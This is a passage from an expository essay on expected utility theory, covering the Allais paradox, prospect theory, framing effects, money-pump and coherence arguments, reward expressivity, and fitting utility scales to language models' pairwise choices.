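Random errors don't explain this pattern well, because they would move both splits towards 50–50, not turn an 80% majority for the smaller prize into a 65% majority for the larger one. The pattern also appears when choices could be played for real money. In *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, Tversky and Kahneman (1981) told participants that one in ten of them would play for real. In one group, 78% chose a sure $30 over an 80% chance of $45, while 58% of another group chose a 20% chance of $45 over a 25% chance of $30.

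Choices can also violate expected utility when neither option is certain. In the 1979 study, 86% preferred a 90% chance of 3,000 to a 45% chance of 6,000, but 73% preferred a 0.1% chance of 6,000 to a 0.2% chance of 3,000. The larger prize is half as likely as the smaller one in both questions.

Helzner (2026), in *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization*, notes that a large 2020 replication confirmed the 1979 patterns, but adds that the choices don't show which axiom has failed. The philosopher Isaac Levi read them as a failure of completeness. On his reading, if someone's probabilities and utilities are indeterminate, they cannot compare some options, and their Allais choices need not violate independence. Most theorists have instead kept completeness and given up independence.

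### The same pattern in bets on events

Allais-type choices also appear when people aren't told the odds. In *Advances in Prospect Theory*, Tversky and Kahneman (1992) offered 156 money managers hypothetical bets on how much the Dow Jones share index would change by the next day's close.

| Bet | Below 30 points | 30 to 35 points | Above 35 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| F | $25,000 | $25,000 | $25,000 |
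| G | $25,000 | 0 | $75,000 |
| F* | 0 | $25,000 | $25,000 |
| G* | 0 | 0 | $75,000 |

F and G pay the same if the change is below 30, and so do F* and G*. By Savage's sure-thing principle, anyone who prefers F to G should prefer F* to G*. But 68% chose F over G, 77% chose G* over F*, and 53% made both choices.

This version also counts against regret as an explanation, the idea that people compare what they got with what the other option would have paid. Regret theory satisfies the sure-thing principle when the same events decide both payoffs, as they do here, so it predicts no reversal.

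### Prospect theory

Like expected utility theory, prospect theory multiplies the value of each outcome by a weight and adds up the results, but it defines both the values and the weights differently.

Outcomes count as gains or losses from a *reference point*, which is usually what the person already has. A *value function* v assigns a value to each gain or loss, with v(0) = 0. It flattens as gains or losses grow, so the difference between winning 100 and 200 matters more than the difference between winning 1,100 and 1,200. It is also steeper for losses than for gains, a property called *loss aversion*. A *weighting function* w turns each stated probability into a decision weight, with w(0) = 0 and w(1) = 1. These weights are not beliefs, so a person may know that a coin is fair and still give a prize that depends on it less than half the weight of a certain prize.

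For a gamble that pays x with probability p, y with probability q and otherwise nothing, the 1979 formula is

V = w(p) × v(x) + w(q) × v(y)

(A slightly different rule applies if the person is sure to win something or sure to lose something.) In 1992 Tversky and Kahneman fitted specific functions:

v(x) = x^α for gains, and −λ × (−x)^α for losses

w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

Tversky and Kahneman (1992) estimated the parameters of prospect theory from 25 graduate students' choices between gambles and lists of sure amounts. The median α, the exponent of the value function, was 0.88 for both gains and losses. The median λ, which measures loss aversion, was 2.25. The median γ, which sets the shape of the probability weighting function, was 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses. With γ below 1, people overweight small probabilities and underweight large ones.

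The raw answers show the same thing. The median student valued a 5% chance of winning $100 at $14, nearly three times its expected value, but a 95% chance at only $78. For losses, a 5% chance of losing $100 was as bad as a sure loss of $8, and a 95% chance was as bad as a sure loss of $84. So the students mostly took risks for unlikely gains and likely losses, and avoided them for likely gains and unlikely losses. This fourfold pattern held for 22 of the 25 students.

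People overweight small probabilities even when the stakes are high. Tversky and Kahneman cite an experiment in Beijing where students could earn three times their normal monthly income in one session. On average, the students valued a 5% chance of a prize at about three times its expected value.

### Why the weights apply to ranked outcomes

Weighting each probability separately can favor a gamble that is plainly worse. For example, it can favor a gamble with a 5% chance of 100 tokens and another 5% chance of 99 over a simple 10% chance of 100. The simple gamble *dominates* the split one, which means that it gives at least as good a chance of reaching every amount and a better chance of reaching some, so nobody would knowingly choose the split gamble.

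With γ = 0.61, though, w(0.05) is about 0.132 and w(0.10) is about 0.186, so two separate 5% chances get more total weight than one 10% chance. If we assume for simplicity that a prize's value equals its number of tokens, the 1979 formula gives the simple gamble a value of 18.6 and the split gamble about 26, which ranks the dominated option higher.

Kahneman and Tversky saw this problem and assumed that people notice dominated options and discard them before weighing anything. This rules out the bad choice but can create a cycle. An agent using the formula prefers the split gamble to a sure 22 tokens, and a sure 22 tokens to the simple gamble. If it also notices that the simple gamble dominates the split one, it prefers the simple gamble of the two, so its preferences form a cycle that no utility index can represent.

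*Cumulative prospect theory*, the 1992 version, avoids both results by weighting ranked outcomes, a method that John Quiggin had proposed for lotteries ten years earlier. For gains, the weight of an outcome is

w(chance of doing at least this well) − w(chance of doing strictly better)

In the split gamble, the 100-token prize has a weight of w(0.05), or 0.132, and the 99-token prize has a weight of w(0.10) − w(0.05), or 0.186 − 0.132, which is about 0.05. The weights now add up to w(0.10) however finely the prize is divided, and the value of the split gamble is slightly below 18.6.

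This works for any gamble on gains. With the prizes ordered from smallest to largest, the gamble's value is the sum of each increase in value from one prize to the next, starting from zero, multiplied by w(the chance of getting at least that prize). A dominating gamble has at least as good a chance of reaching every prize level, and w never falls as the chance rises, so its value can't be lower.

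The same method applies to losses, working up from the worst outcome with a separate weighting function. For acts, the weight attaches directly to each event instead of coming from w(p), and these weights need not add up the way probabilities do.

### The Allais choices reworked

For a gamble that pays either one prize or nothing, the 1979 and 1992 formulas both give a value of w(p) × v(x). The 1992 estimates give weights of about 0.61, 0.29 and 0.26 to chances of 80%, 25% and 20%. The value of 3,000 is 3,000^0.88, or about 1,148, and the value of 4,000 is about 1,478.

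| Option | Weight | Value of prize | Value of option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 for certain | 1 | 1,148 | 1,148 |
| 80% chance of 4,000 | 0.61 | 1,478 | 898 |
| 25% chance of 3,000 | 0.29 | 1,148 | 334 |
| 20% chance of 4,000 | 0.26 | 1,478 | 386 |

The last column uses unrounded weights. The sure 3,000 is worth more than the 80% chance of 4,000, and the 20% chance of 4,000 is worth more than the 25% chance of 3,000, which matches the majority choice in each case.

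Probability weighting causes the reversal. In both questions the larger prize is 80% as likely as the smaller one. But going from certainty to 80% cuts the weight to 61% of its original value, while going from 25% to 20% cuts it only to about 90%. The smaller prize is worth about 78% as much as the larger, which lies between those two figures, so the preference reverses. With these weights, any value exponent between about 0.38 and 1.73 gives the reversal, including an exponent of 1 (a straight-line value function), where the ratio of values is 75%. Under expected utility both weight ratios are exactly 80%, so no ratio of values can lie between them and the preference cannot reverse.

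Tversky and Kahneman didn't fit these estimates to the 1979 answers, so the match is some evidence that the theory generalises. The change of currency doesn't matter, because multiplying every prize by the same number doesn't change how this formula ranks the options. But median estimates can at best predict what most people choose, and a fifth of the 1979 respondents chose the 80% gamble.

### The same outcomes in different words

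In 1981 Tversky and Kahneman asked students to imagine that the United States was preparing for a disease expected to kill 600 people. They described the same two programmes differently to separate groups.

| Wording | Sure programme | Chose it | Risky programme | Chose it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lives saved (152 people) | 200 are saved | 72% | 1/3 chance that 600 are saved, 2/3 chance that nobody is | 28% |
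| Deaths (155 people) | 400 die | 22% | 1/3 chance that nobody dies, 2/3 chance that 600 die | 78% |

Both programmes are the same in the two rows, since 400 of the 600 die if 200 are saved. Nobody answered both versions, so the data don't show any one person switching. But the share choosing the sure programme fell by 50 percentage points from the first wording to the second. If the two groups were alike, at least half of the people in them would have chosen the sure programme in the first wording and the risky one in the second.

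Prospect theory attributes the shift to the reference point. The word "saved" suggests a starting point at which all 600 die, so every survivor is a gain, while "die" suggests one at which everyone lives, so every death is a loss. The 1992 estimates came from choices about money, but they also give the right pattern here. Saving 200 lives has a value of about 106, and a one-third chance of saving 600 has a value of about 94, so the sure programme is preferred. In the other wording, the loss is about 195 for 400 certain deaths and about 157 for a two-thirds chance of 600 deaths, before both are multiplied by the same loss-aversion factor, so the gamble is preferred.

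In the "saved" wording, the curve of the value function accounts for nearly all of the predicted preference, because the weight on a one-third chance is about 0.34, almost the same as the actual probability. In the "die" wording, the weights also matter, because the formula treats a two-thirds chance as 0.56.

The phrase "200 people will be saved" arguably leaves open what happens to the other 400, but the 1979 study has a version with money that avoids this ambiguity. Kahneman and Tversky told 70 people that they had received 1,000 and could take either another 500 or an even chance of another 1,000. They told 68 others that they had received 2,000 and had to either lose 500 or take an even chance of losing 1,000. Both groups chose between a sure 1,500 and an even chance of 1,000 or 2,000, but 84% of the first group chose the sure 1,500, compared with 31% of the second.

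Framing can also change choices through how probabilities are described, without any mention of losses. Kahneman and Tversky gave 141 people a choice in a two-stage game. There is a 75% chance that the game ends in the first stage and pays nothing. Otherwise the player receives either a sure 3,000 or an 80% chance of 4,000, and must choose between them before the game starts. The overall chances are 25% for 3,000 and 20% for 4,000, the same as in the low-odds Allais question. In that question 35% of people chose the smaller prize. In the two-stage game 78% did, close to the 80% who preferred a sure 3,000 when there was no first stage.

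### One ranking or none

Because it uses the same prizes as the Allais choices, the two-stage game separates probability weighting from framing. In the Allais choices, people prefer a sure 3,000 to an 80% chance of 4,000, but a 20% chance of 4,000 to a 25% chance of 3,000. These are four different lotteries, so one ranking can fit both preferences, as the values in the table of reworked choices show (1,148, 898, 386 and 334). But when people prefer the 25% chance of 3,000 in two stages and the 20% chance of 4,000 in one, they rank the same two lotteries in opposite ways, so assigning a number to each lottery cannot reproduce both choices.

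Cumulative prospect theory assigns each lottery a single number, so an agent whose reference point, value function and probability weighting function stay fixed has complete and transitive preferences over lotteries. The agent therefore has a stable utility index, although the index does not have the expected-utility form.

Such an agent even satisfies a restricted form of independence. Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 axioms for acts keep completeness, transitivity and continuity, but require the sure-thing principle only among acts that rank the events in compatible ways. For gains, two acts are compatible if there is no pair of events where one act pays more in the first event and the other pays more in the second. The requirement doesn't cover the Dow Jones bets, because G pays more if the change is below 30 than if it is between 30 and 35, while F* pays less. So the money managers' choices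 violate Savage's axioms but are consistent with the weaker ones.

An agent whose choices depend on framing violates *invariance*, the requirement that two descriptions of the same problem lead to the same choice. In *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions* (1986), Tversky and Kahneman rank the assumptions behind expected utility by how hard they are to give up. The easiest is *cancellation*, their general name for conditions such as independence and the sure-thing principle, followed by transitivity, dominance and finally invariance. Many theorists responded to Allais by dropping cancellation and building a weaker theory of rational choice, but these weaker theories can't accommodate framing effects because they still assume invariance.

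Probability weighting and framing effects can occur separately. Weighting probabilities causes no framing effect if the agent always works out the overall odds and measures outcomes from the same reference point. An agent that uses true probabilities will still show a framing effect if its value function is curved and the wording moves its reference point. Prospect theory combines both, so saying that an agent "fits prospect theory" is ambiguous. The agent has one ranking of final outcomes if its reference point stays fixed, but at best one ranking for each reference point if each new wording moves it.

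Maximising expected value protects an agent from both problems. Tversky and Kahneman observe that framing wouldn't affect preferences if value and weight were both linear. The difference between two expected values would then be the same under any reference point. They also note that people could avoid framing effects by converting every problem to a standard form before choosing, but generally don't. Expertise seems to help little. In a study of lung cancer treatments, describing the same statistics as survival or mortality rates affected experienced physicians as much as clinic patients.

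### Telling curvature from weighting

Two quite different agents can both take a sure 3,000 over an 80% chance of 4,000. One uses true probabilities and has a value function with an exponent below about 0.78. The other values money in proportion to its amount and gives the 80% chance a weight below 0.75.

Choices between one-prize gambles can show that expected utility fails, but they can't show how much of an agent's caution comes from its values and how much from its weights. Asking more questions of this kind doesn't help unless the researcher assumes a particular shape for the value function v or the weighting function w. An agent that ranks these gambles by w(p) × v(x) would rank them in the same order by any positive power of that product. Raising the product to a power raises w and v to that power separately, so some of the curvature can always be moved from v into w. For example,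 weights of 0.61, 0.29 and 0.26 on chances of 80%, 25% and 20%, with a value exponent of 0.88, produce the Allais reversal. Weights of about 0.57, 0.25 and 0.22 with a linear value function produce exactly the same choices, but this second description makes it look as if the agent gives a 25% chance the correct weight and has no diminishing returns to money.

Gambles with two prizes can separate them, if the weights are the same on both sides of the comparison. Offer an even chance of 100 or 20 tokens, and ask what amount x would make an even chance of x or 10 tokens equally good. Under the cumulative formula, the better prize has a weight of w(0.5) and the worse one the remainder, so

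w(0.5) × [v(x) − v(100)] = [1 − w(0.5)] × [v(20) − v(10)]

The experimenter then replaces the 100 with the agent's answer and asks again. The right-hand side hasn't changed, so the second increase in the top prize must add as much value as the first, whatever w(0.5) is. An agent that gives a 0.5 chance a weight of 0.42 and values money in proportion would answer about 114 and then 128, in steps of 14. An agent with the same weight but a square-root value function would answer about 139 and then 185. The growing steps show that its value function is curved. Once the value function is known, the experimenter can use one-prize gambles to find the weights.

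There is also a way to test the weights without knowing the value function. Tversky and Kahneman report that most respondents in a 1990 study by Drazen Prelec preferred a 2% chance of $20,000 to a 1% chance of $30,000. Add a 32% chance of $20,000 to both options and the choice is between a 34% chance of $20,000, and a 1% chance of $30,000 with a 32% chance of $20,000. Most now preferred the gamble with two prizes. Writing v₂₀ and v₃₀ for the values of the prizes, these preferences mean

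w(0.02) × v₂₀ > w(0.01) × v₃₀

w(0.34) × v₂₀ < w(0.01) × v₃₀ + [w(0.33) − w(0.01)] × v₂₀

Replacing w(0.01) × v₃₀ in the second line with the larger w(0.02) × v₂₀, and dividing by v₂₀, gives

w(0.34) − w(0.33) < w(0.02) − w(0.01)

An extra percentage point of probability counts for more near zero than in the middle of the scale, however the agent values money. Researchers have built "ladders" of questions that differ only in a component shared by both options. In one study, summarised on SciSpace, these questions gave a weighting function that is concave up to a probability of about 0.40 and convex beyond it.

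The same choices can imply mild or strong curvature in the value function, depending on which version of prospect theory a researcher uses to interpret them. In 1979 Kahneman and Tversky offered 68 people a 25% chance of 6,000, or a gamble with a 25% chance of 4,000 and another 25% chance of 2,000, and 82% chose the gamble with two prizes. Under the 1979 formula every prize has the same weight, w(0.25), which cancels. The choice therefore tests the value function alone, and the result implies that the values of 4,000 and 2,000 add up to more than the value of 6,000. Under the cumulative formula the weights don't cancel, because the 2,000 has a weight of only w(0.50) − w(0.25), about 0.13. With the 1992 estimates, the single prize scores about 614 and the two prizes about 534, so the formula wrongly predicts that people will prefer the single prize. Predicting the majority choice with those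 weights requires stronger curvature, with a value exponent below about 0.63.

Similarly, the size of the win people need before they accept a possible loss depends on the curve of the value function and the probability weights, as well as on the loss-aversion coefficient λ. With λ at 2.25, the median estimates from the 1992 study together imply that someone would need a possible win of about $274, rather than $225, to accept an even chance of losing $100. The students in the study wanted about $202.

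When answers are noisy, a method that works in principle may need a great many questions. When the same students valued the same gambles in different sessions, the correlation between their valuations averaged only 0.55. Similarly, in Helzner's simulations of estimating beliefs and utilities from choices, adding gambles with known odds made the utilities identifiable in theory but narrowed the uncertainty about them by less than 1% at realistic sample sizes.

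The same difficulties arise in studies of AI models. In *Rethinking Prospect Theory for LLMs*, for example, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) estimate curvature and weighting jointly from two series of lottery choices, and loss aversion from a third. Joint estimates depend on the assumed shapes of v and w, so a model's fitted exponent is hard to interpret without its fitted weights.

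## Arguments that capable or trained agents will come to maximise a utility

People violate expected utility theory in systematic ways, but some researchers expect capable AI agents to follow it more closely, for two main reasons. First, an agent that violates the theory's axioms may accept a series of trades that leaves it worse off than refusing them all, so a capable agent should learn to satisfy the axioms. Second, developers train many agents to maximise expected reward, which closely resembles maximising expected utility.

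### Paying to go in circles

Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, illustrates the first reason with an academic in 1955 choosing between three contracts. Contract A is a full professorship at $5,000, B an associate professorship at $5,500 and C an assistant professorship at $6,000. The academic prefers A to B and B to C, because each step up in rank costs only $500 in salary, but prefers C to A, because C pays $1,000 more.

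The academic starts with A. The dean charges $20 to swap it for C, another $20 to swap C for B, and another $20 to swap B for A. The academic prefers each new contract to the last but ends up with the original one, $60 poorer. The dean can then repeat the cycle, which is called a *money pump*.

An agent's exchange rates can also be inconsistent. Yudkowsky (2017), in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, describes Alice, who has 8 apples and 1 orange. She trades 8 apples for 2 oranges, then one orange for 2 apples and another for 3. She ends up with 1 orange and 5 apples, three fewer apples than she started with. No single relative value of the two fruits fits all her trades, because she gave 4 apples for each orange she received but accepted only 2 and 3 apples for the oranges she gave up. These losses need not benefit anyone else, and Yudkowsky notes that an agent going in circles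 could just as well be wasting time.

The dean's scheme has a weakness, which is that an academic who knows the offers in advance can escape it. Accepting B would lead to paying for A again, so the academic stops at C, having paid $20 for a contract that really is better than A by the academic's own lights. Gustafsson accepts that a convincing money pump must work on someone who knows the whole plan, since losing to a better-informed trader is no sign of irrationality. He therefore changes the order of the offers. Accepting any of them now ends the bargaining:

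1. Pay $20 and keep A.
2. Swap A for B, free.
3. Swap A for C, free.

The academic reasons backwards from the third offer. There the academic would choose C over A, so refusing the second offer means getting C. The academic prefers B to C, so refusing the first offer means getting B. The academic also prefers A to B even after paying $20, and so pays, although refusing all three offers would have left the academic with A for free. In a longer version of the scheme, the same preferences cost the academic over $1,000,000.

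Backward reasoning can go wrong if the academic expects to choose badly after making one mistake. This version mostly avoids the problem because the recommended choice comes first and ends the bargaining.

Some critics say that money pumps prove too much, because they would also count against ordinary preferences. Suppose an agent with such preferences receives an endless series of offers, each paying a little more than the last, but must return the money and pay a penalty if it accepts them all. Accepting each offer looks sensible. Gustafsson answers that an agent with foresight would refuse the first offer if it expected to accept all the later ones, because it would foresee the penalty.

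### The case against Allais choices

Yudkowsky applies the same idea to the independence axiom, using a version of the Allais choices with larger prizes. Suppose an agent prefers a sure $1 million to a 90% chance of $5 million, but prefers a 45% chance of $5 million to a 50% chance of $1 million. A switch can be set to A, the sure $1 million, or B, the 90% chance of $5 million. In one minute someone will toss a coin. On heads the agent gets nothing, and on tails it gets whatever the switch is set to.

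The switch starts at A, which at this point amounts to a 50% chance of $1 million. The agent prefers a 45% chance of $5 million, so it pays a penny to move the switch to B. If the coin lands tails, the agent faces a 90% chance of $5 million, would rather have the sure million, and pays another penny to move the switch back. Leaving the switch alone would have given the same result for two pennies less. (If the coin lands heads, the agent has wasted one penny.)

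An agent with foresight won't pay the first penny, because it knows it would switch back. But Gustafsson has a version in which this agent loses money too. Adapted to the same gambles, it starts with the switch at B and lets the agent pay $1 before the toss to lock it there. The agent knows that without the lock it would move the switch to A after tails, which would give it a 50% chance of $1 million overall. It prefers a 45% chance of $5 million, even after paying $1, so it buys the lock. It could have had the same gamble for free by refusing the lock and leaving the switch alone, so it is $1 poorer however the coin lands.

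The argument assumes that the agent knows every choice it will face, correctly predicts its own later choices, and is willing to pay at least some small amount for anything it strictly prefers. It also assumes that it is irrational to pay for something one could have kept for free. The most disputed assumption, which Gustafsson calls *decision-tree separability*, is that the rational choice now depends only on what the agent can still get, not on past choices or possibilities that are gone.

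Defenders of *resolute choice* reject separability. They hold that an agent can plan before the toss to leave the switch at B and then keep to the plan. Gustafsson replies that after tails the agent prefers the sure million, all things considered, so keeping to the plan means acting against its preference. If the agent instead changes its preference to suit the plan, it concedes that something was wrong with the original preferences. And if it values keeping to plans for their own sake, it gives weight to a decision whose reasons no longer apply.

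These replies are reasonable as claims about rationality but less persuasive as predictions about AI systems. A developer could train an agent to choose a whole plan at the start and carry it out. The agent could rank plans using cumulative prospect theory, which never favours a gamble that is plainly worse than another on offer. It would then show the Allais pattern when choosing between plans, but would never buy the lock. *On The Independence Axiom* (2026), an online essay, also argues that agents can drop independence without becoming exploitable, and that the agents most stable under reflection may be ones that violate it.

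Gustafsson's case for continuity is weaker, as he acknowledges. An agent that refuses any risk of losing its data, however small, will pay the same fixed fee to remove a one-in-a-million risk or a one-in-a-trillion risk. This is close to giving money away, but it isn't quite a money pump, because the agent does get the risk removed.

### Agents that can't compare everything

Yudkowsky describes a large family of "coherence theorems" that link avoiding self-defeating choices to having consistent utilities and probabilities. In *There are no coherence theorems*, Thornley (2023) reviewed the results people usually cite and found none showing that an agent must maximise expected utility to avoid such choices. Losses don't appear in the theorems of von Neumann and Morgenstern or of Savage. Dutch book arguments show that someone with inconsistent probabilities will accept bets that lose for certain,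 which restricts an agent's beliefs but not its preferences. Abraham Wald's complete class theorem, which Yudkowsky describes as the real argument, does concern strategies that are worse than an available alternative, but it assumes complete and transitive preferences. Yudkowsky notes in a footnote that his essay's examples are intuitive arguments rather than theorems.

The dispute matters most for completeness, because Gustafsson's arguments for continuity and for the full versions of transitivity and independence all assume it. In Thornley's example of incomplete preferences, an agent has no preference between a Fabergé egg and its long-lost wedding album. Thornley calls this a *preferential gap*. It differs from indifference because adding a dollar to the egg may not settle the choice, whereas an agent that is indifferent between two pots of $10 will choose whichever one gains an extra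 dollar.

Gustafsson tries to exploit such gaps with a series of offers like the following. The agent has the egg, and accepting any offer ends the bargaining:

1. Pay $1 and keep the egg.
2. Pay $2 and keep the egg.
3. Swap the egg for the album.
4. Swap the egg and $1 for the album.

Suppose the agent is cautious, and avoids any path that might turn out worse than an alternative and can't turn out better. At the last offer it might pay $1 for the album, which is worse than getting it free, so it would accept the third offer. At the second offer it might pay $2 or wait for the album, since it prefers neither. Paying $2 is worse than paying $1, so it accepts the first offer and pays $1 for an egg it already had.

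Thornley answers that an agent can adopt a simple policy of never choosing anything worse than an option it has already turned down. An agent with this policy won't pay $2 after refusing to pay $1, and won't pay for the album after refusing it for free, so it can safely refuse the first offer. Thornley argues that, if the agent's strict preferences are transitive and it can look ahead, the policy protects it from every money pump against incomplete preferences and never makes it act against a preference.

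Gustafsson considers a similar policy and objects that departing from it is not irrational, because past refusals should not affect the present choice. But an agent can follow a harmless policy even if rationality does not require it. This makes Thornley's answer stronger than the resolute reply in the Allais case, where the agent must turn down something it prefers when it chooses.

John Wentworth's essay *Why Subagents?* (2019) describes another way to avoid sure losses. It models an agent as a committee whose members each have a utility function and can veto any trade. The committee cannot trade its way back to where it started with less money, because that would leave every member worse off, and members veto trades that make them worse off.

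The committee still has no single utility function. Suppose one member cares mostly about the egg and another mostly about the album. The committee won't swap the egg for the album plus $1, or the album for the egg plus $1. A utility function would have to rank the egg at least as high as the album plus $1, and the album at least as high as the egg plus $1, which is impossible if extra money is always welcome. So an agent can avoid sure losses without having even an ordinal utility function that stays the same across starting points.

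### Any behaviour maximises something

We can also make every agent an expected-utility maximiser by definition. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* credits Rohin Shah with the point that, whatever an agent does, some utility function ranks the exact history that results above every other. If we assign 1 to the history in which the academic pays the dean $60 and 0 to all other histories, the academic maximises utility perfectly.

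Shah concluded that coherence alone doesn't imply that an agent pursues goals. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, disagrees, arguing that these arguments give some reason to expect agents that consistently make certain favoured outcomes more likely. The disagreement partly depends on what counts as an outcome. Money pumps have force only because they assume that the agent cares about particular things, such as contracts and money. Yudkowsky likewise assumes that Alice wants more fruit, since she lost nothing if she wanted to make exactly those three trades.

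A less extreme redescription can rescue the Allais choices. Koch, Imai and Strzalecki (2026), in *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility*, let utility depend on what the agent receives and also on what the other option would have paid. They use a formula from David Bell's regret theory:

utility = payoff + 1 − exp(−λ × (payoff − forgone payoff))

A positive difference adds at most 1, but a large negative difference subtracts a great deal. With λ = 0.003 and independent gambles, the formula gives these values for the choices that Kahneman and Tversky used:

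| Option | Expected payoff | Effect of regret | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 for certain | 3,000 | −15 | 2,985 |
| 80% chance of 4,000 | 3,200 | −1,620 | 1,580 |
| 25% chance of 3,000 | 750 | −24,414 | −23,664 |
| 20% chance of 4,000 | 800 | −1,620 | −820 |

These totals reproduce the usual pattern of choices. The choices no longer violate independence because getting nothing after turning down a sure 3,000 now counts as a different outcome from simply getting nothing. Koch and colleagues prove that preferences of this kind satisfy all the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms if outcomes include what the agent gave up. If outcomes include only what the agent receives, its preferences can be intransitive.

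Letting utility depend on the prize forgone as well as the prize received makes the theory less predictive. For ten possible prizes, an ordinary utility function needs ten numbers, but a function of both prizes can need a hundred. Knowing how an agent chooses between two gambles may then be little help in predicting how it will treat either one when the alternative is different. Bell's formula is more predictive because a single parameter fixes all of the regret terms. But it implies that missing out on 4,000 hurts about as much as losing 163,000, which is hard to take literally. Regret also can't explain the reversals among the Dow Jones bets.

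Gustafsson limits redescription by counting two outcomes as different only if it is rational to care about the difference. Under this rule, the academic can't treat "A, having paid for it needlessly" as a separate outcome, because it is irrational to care about a lost opportunity for its own sake. The rule depends on which concerns are rational, and people disagree about that. Yudkowsky is more permissive and accepts that someone might value the feeling of certainty, but asks whether a minute of that feeling is worth giving up a likely $5 million. In his version of the choices, an expected-utility maximiser should choose the chance at $5 million both times if the extra $4 million is worth more than one ninth as much as the first million, and neither time if it is worth less.

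### What a reward can express

Money pumps show that certain agents would lose in some possible situation, but not that they will ever face it. Training shapes agents' behaviour more directly. In *reinforcement learning*, a program takes a series of actions and receives a number, the *reward*, after each one. Training makes actions that led to higher total reward more likely. Richard Sutton's *reward hypothesis* holds that everything we mean by goals amounts to maximising the expected sum of such a reward.

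Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out exactly which preferences this covers. They start from preferences over lotteries whose outcomes are histories, meaning sequences of observations and actions. If these preferences satisfy the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms, every history has a utility, and a developer could reward each step by how much it raises that utility. But such a reward may depend on everything that has happened so far. Developers usually want a *Markov* reward, which depends only on the latest step, and for this they need a fifth axiom. The theorem is that preferences satisfy all five axioms exactly when their utility has the form

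u(step, then history h) = r(step) + γ(step) × u(h)

where r is the reward for the step and γ, between 0 and 1, discounts whatever follows. The fifth axiom, *temporal γ-indifference*, requires that putting the same step before two histories always shrinks the difference between their utilities by the same factor γ. If γ is 1 the step leaves the difference unchanged, so an agent that must delay one of two equally likely histories doesn't mind which.

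An agent whose utility is the square root of its total tokens violates this axiom. If it has already received 10 tokens, the value of another 10 falls from 3.16 to 1.31, which is 41% of what it was, while the value of another 90 falls only to 72%. No single γ can equal both 41% and 72%. A developer can avoid this problem by making the reward depend on the running total, giving a reward of 3.16 for the first 10 tokens and 1.31 for the next 10. So reward training can produce this kind of risk aversion, but a reward that counts each token equally favours risk neutrality about tokens.

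Some goals violate the independence axiom. Suppose a self-driving taxi should earn as much as possible while keeping its expected safety score at zero or above. Plan A earns 5 with a score of 0, and plan B earns 10 with a score of −1, so A is better because B breaks the limit. Suppose each plan is then mixed 50/50 with a third plan that earns nothing and has a score of 1. The mixture with A earns 2.5 on average and the mixture with B earns 5. Both are within the limit, so the mixture with B is better, and this reversal violates independence. Bowling and colleagues use a similar example to show that constrained goals may have no equivalent reward.

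Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, had already found simple tasks that no Markov reward captures. In one, an agent must take different actions in two situations, but it doesn't matter which action it takes in which situation. A reward for each action in each situation can't express this, because whether an action is right depends on what the agent does in the other situation. They also give efficient algorithms that check whether a Markov reward can express a given task and construct one if it can.

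### What training leaves undecided

These results concern the preferences that a designer can encode in a reward, not the preferences of the trained program. Bowling and colleagues themselves distinguish a stated goal from the behaviour that emerges in pursuit of it.

Suppose a developer trains an agent only on choices between gambles that each offer a 50% chance of a prize, and rewards it with whatever it wins. "Choose the higher expected value" and "choose the larger prize" always pick the same gamble in training, so both rules earn the maximum reward. The agent is then offered a choice between a 10% chance of 100 tokens and a 90% chance of 50. The expected values are 10 and 45, so an agent that learned the expected-value rule would choose the 90% chance of 50, while one that learned the larger-prize rule would choose the 10% chance of 100. The training rewards don't determine which rule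 the agent has learned. Abel, Dabney and colleagues leave open how reward affects learning, and whether it produces the right kind of thinking as well as the right behaviour.

A language model can maximise expected reward perfectly and still have no stable utility function over money. When it answers a question about a hypothetical gamble, it doesn't receive the winnings. If its developer used human ratings as the reward, training favoured answers that raters liked. If raters prefer cautious advice about pensions and bold advice about prize draws, a model that maximises expected reward will give both. It could also show framing effects, if raters approve of different answers to differently worded versions of the same problem.

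### Learning from human text

Before any reward training, developers train language models to predict text, most of which people wrote. The usual measure of error is lowest when the model gives each continuation the probability with which it occurs. If the training text contained many answers to the Allais questions in the proportions that Kahneman and Tversky found, the best predictor would show the same reversal and so violate independence. A good predictor would also show framing effects, because it would learn how people's answers change with the wording.

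A model that imitates people can have inconsistent preferences even when every writer in its training data is consistent. Suppose a third of writers rank three options A, B, C, a third rank them B, C, A and a third rank them C, A, B. Two thirds then prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C and two thirds prefer C to A. A model that matched these proportions would have a cycle in its most frequent answers.

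Real training text includes worked examples that multiply payoffs by probabilities and textbooks that explain why the Allais choices are inconsistent. A model may learn to give the textbook answer to a famous problem and the common human answer to an unfamiliar one. Later reward training can also favour calculation, for instance by rewarding correct solutions to maths problems. If larger models turn out to be more coherent, better imitation of careful writers could explain this just as well as pressure to avoid losses.

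## Utilities fitted to language models' pairwise choices

Larger models seem to make more coherent choices. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, fitted a numerical scale to each model's choices between hundreds of outcomes and found that the scale predicted choices more accurately for larger models. They concluded that these models have coherent values and increasingly resemble expected-utility maximisers. There is good evidence that the models rank outcomes, but much weaker evidence that they value gambles by expected utility, and stricter tests suggest that even the ranking is less stable than it appears.

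### Building a scale from noisy answers

The 500 outcomes are short sentences. Some concern the model ("You receive a kayak"), and others concern the world, such as a 10% fall in global poverty or an asteroid impact. Mazeika and colleagues showed a model two outcomes at a time, labelled A and B, asked which state of the world it would prefer, and told it to answer with one letter. They usually asked ten times at temperature 1, then swapped the two outcomes and asked ten more times. The main experiments cover 23 models from before 2025. Of these, 18 have public weights and 5 are commercial, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

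The outcomes form 124,750 pairs, so the researchers asked about only some of them. They began with random pairs and fitted an initial scale. They then added pairs whose outcomes seemed close in value and had appeared in few comparisons.

The scale is a random utility model named after the psychologist Louis Thurstone. Each outcome x has a mean utility μ(x) and a standard deviation σ(x), which measures how much its utility varies from one answer to the next. The model answers as if it drew a utility for each outcome from a bell curve and picked the outcome with the higher draw. The chance that it chooses x over y is then

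P(x over y) = Φ( [μ(x) − μ(y)] / √[σ(x)² + σ(y)²] )

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z.

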